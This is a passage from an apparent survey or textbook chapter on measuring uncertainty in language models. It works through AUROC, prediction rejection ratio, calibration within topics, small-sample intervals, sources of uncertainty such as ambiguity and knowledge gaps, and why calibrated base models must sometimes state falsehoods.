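AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,023 of them, and 684 are ties, which count as half:

AUROC = (1,023 + 684/2) / 2,100 = 0.65

Only the order of the scores matters. Halving every confidence score would ruin the calibration and leave the AUROC at 0.65.

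The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures the same ability through a practical use of it, which is to discard doubtful answers. The researcher discards answers starting with the most uncertain and plots the accuracy of the remainder. The area under this curve is then compared with two others, one for discarding at random and one for an oracle that discards every wrong answer first:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

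A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and 0 is no better than chance. In the example, discarding the 20 least confident answers raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74, and discarding the next 30 raises it to 0.82. The oracle reaches 1.00 after discarding 30 answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) limits rejection to 75 per cent of answers, since a system that rejects nearly everything is of little use. With that limit, the PRR in the example is 0.32. On questions with a single right answer, the 16 methods in that paper had PRRs between 0.45 and 0.64, averaged over five models.

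Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. Cacioli imagines two models. Model A has a confidence of 0.90 in every answer and gets 90 per cent right. Model B gets 80 per cent right, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
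| Model B | 0.80 | 0.16 | +0.08 | 0.074 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. With Model B, which is poorly calibrated, a user who rejected every answer with confidence below 0.90 would never accept a wrong one. B has the better Brier score despite its lower accuracy, because its resolution outweighs its poor reliability.

Real models show a similar mismatch between ranking and calibration. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested an open reasoning model from the Qwen family on 1,500 short factual questions. Agreement among 16 samples had a good AUROC, 0.825, but its calibration error (the square-root version) was 0.251. Stated confidence did badly on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.559 and an error of 0.778.

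### Calibration within topics

Each of these scores describes a whole set of answers, and a set can mix topics on which the model behaves very differently. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of its answers to 100 biology questions and 100 law questions, and gets 95 right in biology and 65 in law.

| | Right | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
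| Biology | 95 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Law | 65 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Both | 160 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled questions but off by 15 points in each topic. The pooled result is useful only to someone who asks about both subjects equally often. A lawyer who relies on the 0.80 will find that 35 per cent of the answers are wrong, rather than the 20 per cent the score implies. The errors also cancel only because the two topics have equal numbers of questions. With 50 biology questions and 150 law questions, pooled accuracy would be 0.725, and the model would look overconfident by 7.5 points. More generally, Matta and colleagues point out that good calibration on a benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on any topic within it.

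Calibration within a group means that confidence matches accuracy among the questions in that group. For a group *g*, this requires that at every confidence level *v*:

P(right | confidence = *v*, question in *g*) = *v*

Multicalibration requires confidence scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, which is useful because a question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) contrasts multicalibration with calibrating each group separately, which works only if no question belongs to two groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) brought the idea to language models and presented algorithms for achieving it.

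No finite set of answers meets the condition exactly, so in practice the condition includes a tolerance α. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a definition that limits the average squared gap in each group to α divided by the group's share of all questions. In the example, law makes up half the questions and has a squared gap of 0.15² = 0.0225. With α = 0.01, the limit for law is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the model fails. A topic with 1 per cent of the questions would have a limit of 1, which no squared gap can exceed. Because the limit is much looser for small topics, multicalibration guarantees little about a rare topic unless α is very small.

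Errors can also cancel within a topic, so confidence that matches accuracy on average can still be too high for some answers and too low for others. Fedorova and colleagues corrected a small Qwen model's confidence by topic, then examined its computer security answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. Average confidence was 76.1 per cent, close to the accuracy of 74.7 per cent. But accuracy was only 50.0 per cent when the reasoning trace contained several plausible answers, compared with 90.6 per cent for the rest, even though average confidence was about 76 per cent in both groups. The comparison involves fewer than 100 answers, but a gap of 40 points is too large to put down to chance.

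### Comparing topics when accuracy differs

It is tempting to compute ECE for each topic and conclude that the model judges its own knowledge worst where the ECE is highest. The trouble is that ECE changes with accuracy even when confidence doesn't change at all. If a model gives every answer the confidence *q* and has accuracy *a*, then:

ECE = |*a* − *q*|

Brier score = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

If a model's confidence is always 0.90, its expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between 0.90 and its accuracy. ECE is therefore 0.05 in a subject where accuracy is 0.85 and 0.25 in one where accuracy is 0.65. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this relationship in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* to explain why stronger models tend to look better calibrated. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

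Their main remedy is to reweight the answers so that both sides have the same accuracy. In the two-topic example, each right biology answer gets a weight of 0.65/0.95 = 0.68 and each wrong one a weight of 0.35/0.05 = 7. Weighted accuracy in biology is then 0.65, and the model is overconfident by 15 points in both subjects. The apparent contrast between underconfidence and overconfidence came entirely from the difference in accuracy. In comparisons of small and large models, the correction changed which model was better calibrated in up to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the method. The correction can be fragile, though, because a few answers may carry much of the weight. In the example, the five wrong biology answers carry more than a third of the total.

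Whether to make the correction depends on the purpose. The uncorrected figure is enough for a lawyer who needs to know whether answers to legal questions scored 0.80 are right 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is worse at recognising its own mistakes in law also needs the corrected figure.

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers, but it does depend on which questions the model gets right and wrong, and hard questions tend to lower it. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, some right answers to hard questions are lucky guesses, which a confidence score can't distinguish from wrong guesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy and found that many of them also depended strongly on how well people did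 on the task.

The clearest evidence that question difficulty affects AUROC in language models comes from a comparison of languages rather than topics. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models the same school and university questions in English and in 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages. Confidence ranked answers to these English questions poorly too. As a control, Grimbly instead discarded right English answers at random until accuracy matched, which leaves AUROC unchanged on average. The drop in English AUROC was therefore caused by harder questions rather than by the lower share of right answers.

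This does not prove that the original gap was only about difficulty. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models still had lower accuracy in the African languages at almost every difficulty level. The questions may be harder for a model in those languages, or its confidence may be weaker there, and the data cannot distinguish these explanations. Grimbly recommends reporting the gap with and without adjusting for difficulty. The same advice applies to comparing law with biology, which is harder because the two subjects have no translated questions in common.

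Pooling topics before computing AUROC can also inflate the result. Suppose someone corrects the two-topic model by setting its confidence to 0.95 in biology and 0.65 in law. Within each topic, all answers still have the same confidence, so the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones and AUROC is 0.50. Pooled AUROC is 0.73, because many of the pairs match a right biology answer with a wrong law answer. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data differs from the pattern in every group, and reports the average of the separate AUROCs instead.

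*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compares 35 uncertainty methods on one model's 11,019 answers to four tests. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, the ranking fully reversed: the method with the higher AUROC on every test had the lower AUROC on some mixture of the four. Some of those mixtures may never occur in practice. Pooled AUROC is still the right choice for a system that applies one confidence threshold to every subject, but a study of topics needs a separate AUROC for each topic.

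### Intervals for small topics

With 100 questions in a topic, even accuracy is uncertain. The textbook 95 per cent interval is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 56 to 74 per cent for the 65 right answers in law. Intervals calculated this way tend to be too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that they contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, even though 20 right answers out of 20 don't prove that the model's true accuracy is 100 per cent.

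Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With observed accuracy *p*, *n* questions and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for accuracy runs from 55 to 74 per cent in law, from 89 to 98 per cent in biology, and from 84 to 100 per cent for 20 right answers out of 20. In the two-topic example, subtracting the law and biology limits from the model's constant confidence of 0.80 shows that it is overconfident by 6 to 25 points in law and underconfident by 9 to 18 points in biology. Both intervals exclude zero, so 100 questions are enough to establish the direction of a 15-point error, but not its size.

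When confidence varies between answers, researchers usually calculate the interval with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the questions, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for accuracy were also too narrow in small samples, and the bootstrap does not remove the upward bias of ECE. For a topic with few questions, it helps to report the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidence scores, such as the 0.05 calculated earlier. For the squared version of ECE, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval directly.

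A reliable AUROC requires enough right and wrong answers. The biology topic has only five wrong answers, so an AUROC of 0.75 there would have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. The rheumatology paper gives no AUROC when a model has fewer than five right or five wrong answers, which excluded its most accurate models on one test. Accurate models make few mistakes, so testing them requires more questions per topic. Rahnev's human data suggest that having more answers also makes a small change in the confidence ratings easier to detect. Corrupting 2 per cent of the ratings lowered the 17 measures by an average of 1.04 standard deviations of their random variation with 400 answers, but by only 0.35 with 50.

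Testing many topics makes false alarms more likely. MMLU has 57 subjects, so even if a model were perfectly calibrated in all of them, about three of the 95 per cent intervals for overconfidence would exclude zero by chance. A striking result for one subject therefore needs to be confirmed on a second set of questions, unless the researcher had chosen that subject in advance.

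## What in a question makes the model's answers uncertain?

A model can be equally uncertain about a law question and a biology question for different reasons. It may never have learned the answer to the law question, while the biology question may have ten good answers, all of which it has learned. A single uncertainty score does not distinguish these cases, although the user would want the model to respond differently in each.

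### Three sources, and the randomness of decoding

*Why Don't You Know?* distinguishes three sources of uncertainty by what a system should do about them.

| Source | Example question | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap: the model has not learned the answer | Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly around Jammu, gained official recognition in India in 2003? (Dogri) | Look it up, or decline to answer |
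| Input ambiguity: the question has several readings or leaves out needed information | Which Indo-Aryan language from that region has official recognition in India? | Ask which region the user means |
| Output variability: several different answers are correct | What is an example of an animal that lives in the desert? | Simply answer |

All three depend on the model as well as the question. One model may know about Dogri and another may not, depending on their training. Tang and colleagues make the same point about ambiguity by separating world ambiguity, the number of valid answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. World ambiguity is the same for every model. The larger models in their tests could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving them all.

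Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, add the randomness of decoding as a source. They asked Google's open model Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in Hanna-Barbera's cartoons of *The Addams Family*. With greedy decoding it always gave the correct answer, John Astin, but with random sampling it sometimes said Ted Cassidy. They recommend changing the sampling settings in such cases. That would help with this question, but sampling could only produce Cassidy because the model had already given him some probability. Greedy decoding hides this spread of probability across answers without removing its cause. They also found that disagreement between randomly sampled answers predicted errors much better than disagreement under greedy decoding or beam search, another method that looks for the most probable text.

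### A controlled comparison

Comparing existing sets of ambiguous and unambiguous questions does not isolate how each source affects uncertainty scores, because the sets also differ in subject and style. *Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem with matched triplets, each containing three versions of the same question. The researchers started with 592 questions that have several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question so that only one randomly chosen answer remained correct, and it wrote a second version that asks for any one of the valid answers. For the ambiguous version, it removed a key detail from the single-answer question so that no reading was clearly more likely than the others.

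Human annotators checked every question. The ambiguous ones needed the most work, with 218 edited and 26 rejected, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little. The final set had 539 complete triplets, or 1,617 questions.

Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 marked the answers, and in a sample of each question type it agreed with a human marker at least 98 per cent of the time. It marked an answer to an ambiguous question as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. The models had no instructions to do so and almost never did. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 per cent for Qwen and zero for the other three.

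The researchers then computed the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 16 uncertainty methods, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. They pooled the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones, because they could not measure how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones on a set with almost no right answers. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the methods. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

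| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
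| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

All 16 methods did best on questions with one right answer, where a gap in the model's knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. Stated confidence lost the most when several answers were valid, with its average score falling from 0.611 to 0.262. Its score fell from 0.764 to 0.076 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 figures are imprecise and less reliable than the averages, because that model got only 28 of the single-answer questions and 44 of the multi-answer questions wrong.

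The drops in the column with ambiguous questions are harder to interpret because adding questions that the models nearly always get "wrong" changes the share of errors as well as the source of uncertainty. The choice of measure also matters more. For sequence probability on GPT-4.1, PRR fell from 0.495 to 0.424, while AUROC rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.729. But AUROC also fell for most combinations of model and method.

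The main experiments left out reasoning models. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the researchers used five methods that need only text, and all five again did best on single-answer questions. Stated confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.475 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.209 for GPT-5.6 when several answers were valid. All the questions were short, factual and in English, so the drops may differ in size for essays or code.

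### Why several good answers look like ignorance

Suppose a question has *N* equally good answers and the model knows all of them. If it has no reason to prefer one, it gives each a probability of 1/*N*. The negative logarithm of the probability of whichever answer it writes is then:

−log(1/*N*) = log *N*

The entropy is the same, since it averages this quantity over *N* equally likely answers:

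H = −*N* × (1/*N*) × log(1/*N*) = log *N*

A model asked to name a desert animal has an entropy of 2.30 nats if it is equally likely to give any of ten correct answers. A model evenly split between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia has an entropy of only 0.69 nats. Entropy therefore makes the first model look more than three times as uncertain, even though only the second is guessing. Grouping answers by meaning does not help, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things. Measuring agreement between samples also fails, since two samples name the same animal only one time in ten.

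In practice a model also puts some probability on wrong answers. If the valid answers share a total probability *c* equally, the score for any one of them is:

−log(*c*/*N*) = log *N* − log *c*

Only the second part depends on the model's knowledge. With *c* = 0.9 and *N* = 10, the score is 2.30 + 0.11 = 2.41 nats, almost all of which comes from the number of good answers. Subtracting log *N* would correct the score, but a system rarely has a count of the good answers to a question. Models also tend to favour some valid answers over others, which makes the entropy over the valid answers lower than log *N*.

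The same reasoning may explain an exception in the triplet results. For Llama 3.1 8B, 4 of the 16 methods did slightly better on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one, and for Qwen 2.5 14B, 7 did. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that these smaller models may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, so their probability stays concentrated. For the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, and for Gemma, every method did worse on questions with several valid answers.

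### Why an ambiguous question can look certain

Ambiguity need not spread the probability at all. A model's probability for an answer is a sum over the possible readings of the question:

*p*(answer | question) = Σ *p*(reading | question) × *p*(answer | reading)

Suppose a model knows who voiced the snake in both films of *The Jungle Book*, but gives the 2016 reading a probability of 0.95. The entropy of its answers is then only 0.20 nats. If half of all users mean the older film, its usual answer is wrong half the time. The entropy here depends only on the probability the model gives each reading, which can be far from how often people intend it.

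In the triplet study, the models' uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for questions they answered wrongly, so a threshold that catches wrong answers would miss many of the ambiguous ones. The paper mentions another possible reason for the lower uncertainty, that a generic answer compatible with several readings can have a high probability.

Ambiguity can also raise uncertainty, as when a model divides its probability between different readings of a question. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, use the example of a question about how many levels *Pac-Man* has. Valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave a 73.8 per cent chance that the model's answer was wrong. When the researchers added an estimate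 of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance of error fell to almost zero.

Across whole datasets, the two effects seem to largely cancel out. On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, semantic entropy distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence of whether a user needs to clarify the question.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that their ambiguity estimates improved the prediction of errors. For Qwen3-14B, the PRR of semantic entropy rose from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Information about ambiguity may not have caused all of this gain, because using the ambiguity labels instead of the estimates raised the PRR on TriviaQA only to 0.673. The researchers think that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the estimates may also carry other information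 about whether an answer is wrong. The TriviaQA labels also contain mistakes, since they came from another language model.

### Why the spread cannot reveal its source

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that these difficulties are not due to poor design of particular methods. They compare the model's distribution over answers, *p*, with a true distribution, *p*\*, and divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

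total = H(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

The entropy H(*p*\*) measures how much the correct answers vary. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the knowledge gap. It is zero when the model's distribution equals the true one and grows as the two differ more.

When only one answer is right, H(*p*\*) is zero and the knowledge gap is −log of the probability the model gives to that answer. Entropy is then a good guide to the gap, and high entropy always implies a large one. For example, a model that divides its probability evenly among three possible birthplaces for Judi Dench gives the right one at most a third, so its knowledge gap is at least log 3, or 1.10 nats. A model can also be wrong with low entropy, but Tomov and colleagues show that such cases must be uncommon if the model is accurate on average and often confident.

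Now suppose the question asks for one component of the fire triangle, and the model divides its probability evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen. Its entropy is again 1.10 nats, but all three answers are right and its knowledge gap is almost zero. The two distributions have the same shape, so any formula that uses only the probabilities gives both the same value. The general theorem is that for any distribution a model produces over *K* answers, there is one possible truth for which the gap is zero and another for which it is at least log *K*.

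Using several models does not remove the problem. Suppose three models are each certain of a different component. They disagree as much as possible, which the standard formula would count as ignorance. But if the true distribution is even across the three components, the average of their predictions is exactly right.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known values of *p*\*, so they counted how often Wikipedia supports each valid answer to 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, for example, 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna gave probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then compared pairs of questions and computed how often each method gave the higher score to the question with the larger knowledge gap. Chance is 0.5. The table shows the range over six models, except that the disagreement scores come from two groups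 of three models.

| Method | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA with *p*\* | AmbigQA with *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probes on hidden states | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The methods' performance fell steadily as the entropy of the true answers rose. On the questions with the most varied answers, several methods did worse than chance, so a higher uncertainty score tended to mean that the model knew more. The proofs do not cover probes, which use information beyond the output probabilities, but the probes did little better.

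The seriousness of this failure depends on what counts as a knowledge gap. Under the definition used here, the ideal model names Elsa two-thirds of the time and Anna one-third, because Wikipedia mentions them in that proportion. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.98 has a gap of about 0.67 nats, even though "Elsa" is a valid answer. The triplet study counts any valid answer as right, which is closer to what users care about. In that study, the methods got worse but did not fall to chance on average. The impossibility result is more general than the experiment because it holds for any true distribution.

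### Attempts to split the total

Since one distribution cannot reveal its source, methods that try to split the uncertainty change something and observe whether the answers change with it.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, change the question. A model first writes several clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one would be that the country is the United States. The model then answers each clarified version, and the method averages the resulting distributions. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

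total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

Suppose the *Jungle Book* question has two equally likely clarifications. For the 1967 film, the model gives Holloway a probability of 1. For the 2016 film, it splits the probability evenly between Johansson and another actor. Averaging the two distributions gives Holloway 0.50 and the other two actors 0.25 each, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. The entropies for the separate clarifications are 0 and 0.69 nats, an average of 0.35. This 0.35 comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, and the remaining 0.69 nats come from the ambiguity about which film the user means.

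The second part measures a knowledge gap only if input ambiguity is the sole reason a perfect model would be uncertain, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. A question that asks for a desert animal needs no clarification, so the whole log *N* ends up in the part meant to measure ignorance. The method also relies on the model to generate the relevant readings. A model that has no knowledge of the 1967 film won't propose it as a reading, so a knowledge gap can make an ambiguous question look clear.

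Tang and colleagues build this dependence into their method, CircleClar. It asks the model several times to list all plausible answers, has it write a clarified question for each, and then checks whether the model gives the same answer to the clarified question. Answers that the model reliably repeats count as available to it. The system should abstain if no answer passes the check, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if more than one does. The check removes many invented alternatives, especially in small models, but a false answer that the model gives consistently will pass.

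Their tests compared the recovered answers with the valid answers each model could give, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises missed and spurious answers. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 74 with CircleClar and 64 with an adapted version of the Hou method. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 69 with CircleClar and 78 with the adapted Hou method. GPT-5.5 scored 68 when asked just once for all plausible answers, so the elaborate check may matter less as models improve.

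Taparia and colleagues instead measure three components separately, each as the semantic entropy of five answers. They measure input ambiguity by paraphrasing the question. They measure knowledge gaps by training five slightly different versions of the model, each with a small set of added parameters and a different random seed. They measure the effect of decoding by sampling repeatedly from one model with one prompt. The table shows how well each component predicted wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, measured by AUROC.

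| Component | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (input ambiguity) | 0.705 | 0.761 |
| Model versions (knowledge gaps) | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Repeated sampling (decoding) | 0.731 | 0.636 |

Oddly, the component meant to detect missing knowledge did no better than chance on a test of factual knowledge, probably because the five versions share nearly all their parameters and so have the same gaps in knowledge. The label "input ambiguity" is also questionable, because paraphrasing measures sensitivity to wording. A faithful paraphrase of "Who is the president of this country?" still doesn't name the country, and the answers to a clear question could vary greatly with its wording if the model barely knows the answer.

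Taparia and colleagues warn that the components of uncertainty overlap and don't add up to a total. An ambiguous prompt can spread the probability over several readings, which appears as decoding randomness. Even for one question, the source of uncertainty can be hard to identify. In their example, Gemma consistently gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, perhaps because it lacked the fact or because "first" could refer to his first credited role or his first appearance on screen.

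Comparing separately trained models avoids the problem of shared parameters. Lin and colleagues point out that the classical formula, which measures ignorance as disagreement between models, gives zero when there is only one model, so all of that model's uncertainty counts as noise in the task. *Uncovering Confident Failures* therefore compares several models of similar size. If they disagree with each other more than with themselves, it attributes the difference to missing knowledge. For example, if one model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and two others always name Canberra, each looks certain alone, but the comparison reveals a problem. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and if they were asked to name a desert animal, different correct answers would still look like ignorance.

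Comparing a small model with a larger one can also indicate which of the small model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied tokens that a small model was uncertain about. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a larger model is confident that "Sweden" comes next, so the small model's uncertainty counts as a knowledge gap. After just "Vänern is", the larger model is uncertain too, because many continuations are natural. In Wikipedia articles, the tokens that only the small model was uncertain about were often dates, names and technical terms.

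The researchers then trained probes on the small model's hidden states to predict whether the larger model would be confident. With pairs such as LLaMA 7B and 65B, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia text, and the same probes stayed above 0.8 on other kinds of text such as computer code. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could have succeeded using only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers trained and tested the probes on tokens with nearly the same small-model entropy. A small model's hidden states therefore contain some information about the source of its uncertainty that its entropy lacks.

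This approach assumes that the larger model has learned nearly everything that can be known. Any fact that both models lack therefore counts as unknowable, which the researchers list as the main limitation. They also predicted single tokens in running text, including choices of wording, whereas Tomov and colleagues trained their probes to predict gaps over whole answers. This may partly explain why the two sets of probes performed so differently.

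### How information in the prompt changes uncertainty

Adding information to a question should reduce ambiguity, and Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, give a formal version of this idea. They describe a model as working out the task from the prompt, deciding on the content of a response, and putting that content into words. The entropy of the response is then at most the sum of three terms:

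uncertainty about the task + uncertainty in choosing the content + variation that remains once the content is settled

Relevant details reduce the first term, and a better model reduces the second. The third includes different wordings of the same answer and tasks with a random outcome, such as tossing a coin. According to the theorem, uncertainty falls as the prompt becomes more informative, but the full result assumes a model that has learned each of these steps perfectly. The theorem also holds only on average, so a single new symptom can make a second diagnosis plausible and leave a model less certain than before.

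The effect of missing information can be measured without assuming a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues removed increasing amounts of the case descriptions in 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical examination, by sentence, fact or token, and sampled 100 responses to each version. As they removed more, the entropy of the answers rose and accuracy fell in all the models tested. Gemma 2 27B with the full description outperformed GPT-4o-mini with up to 80 per cent of the text. Adding irrelevant information could also increase uncertainty.

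These results can be consistent with the triplet study, where models stayed confident after a key detail was removed, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared each shortened question with its complete version, while the triplet study compared ambiguous questions with wrongly answered ones. Removing a detail can raise a model's uncertainty and still leave it lower than for a typical mistake. The question format may also matter, since a list of diagnoses shows the model the alternatives, whereas an open question lets it answer under one interpretation without considering others.

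### Could the sources differ between subjects?

If these sources of uncertainty are more common in some subjects than in others, a model's average uncertainty will differ between subjects even if its knowledge of them is equally good. Legal questions may often leave out the country or the date. Medical questions may often have several acceptable answers, while textbook mathematics problems usually state everything needed for a single answer. For questions about minor historical figures, uncertainty may come mostly from gaps in the model's knowledge.

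The effect could be large. Suppose a third of the medical questions in a test have ten equally good answers, and all other questions have one. A model that gives only correct answers, and gives each of them with equal probability, would have an average entropy of 0.77 nats in medicine and zero in mathematics. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the model is worse at medicine.

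This is only a hypothesis, since none of these studies counted the sources by subject. Indirect evidence suggests that their frequency varies between sets of questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that over 50 per cent of questions are ambiguous in AmbigQA, which uses naturally occurring queries, compared with about 16 per cent in TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote. Both cover general knowledge, so the difference may have more to do with who wrote the questions than with their subject. The sources can also vary within a subject. Tomov and colleagues contrast two questions about diabetes. One asks which hormone people with type 1 lack, and the answer is insulin. The other asks for a drug to treat type 2, and several are suitable.

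## How does training shape what a model is confident about?

When a model is unsure about a minor historical figure, the most likely reason is that its pretraining text contained little or nothing about that person. Each appearance of a fact changes the model's parameters only slightly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the expected change is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A common fact repeatedly changes the parameters in the same direction, while a fact that appears once makes a single small change that later text can undo.

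When a model has not retained a fact, it may learn to guess from similar cases. For example, if it has not retained what a certain person in eighteenth-century France did for a living, it can still lower its average penalty in training by predicting a common occupation, such as peasant. If most such people were peasants, the model will give that answer a high probability and be confidently wrong about the exceptions.

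Some subjects contain more rare facts than others. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on standardised bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. They also cite a test in which open models missed about 60 per cent of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms.

### Why a calibrated base model must make mistakes

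*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that base models, which have only been pretrained, will state falsehoods even if their training text contains none.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is true. Half of the test statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random falsehoods. Any language model can be used for this task by accepting a statement when the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. For a person's birthday, there are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

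Each mistake by the judge implies errors in the model's writing. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability, and most of the missing probability must lie on false statements, which are far more numerous. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives:

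error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test. |V| is the number of true statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their actual share of the text.

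Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones and gets half of the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which matches the model's actual chance of writing a wrong date.

Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. This share can therefore be used to estimate how often a model will face a fact it had no chance to learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then about 20 per cent of further birthdays from the same source will be missing from the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess the missing ones, and a calibrated model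 should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate is then about 8 per cent with a million birthdays and about 18 per cent with 100 million.

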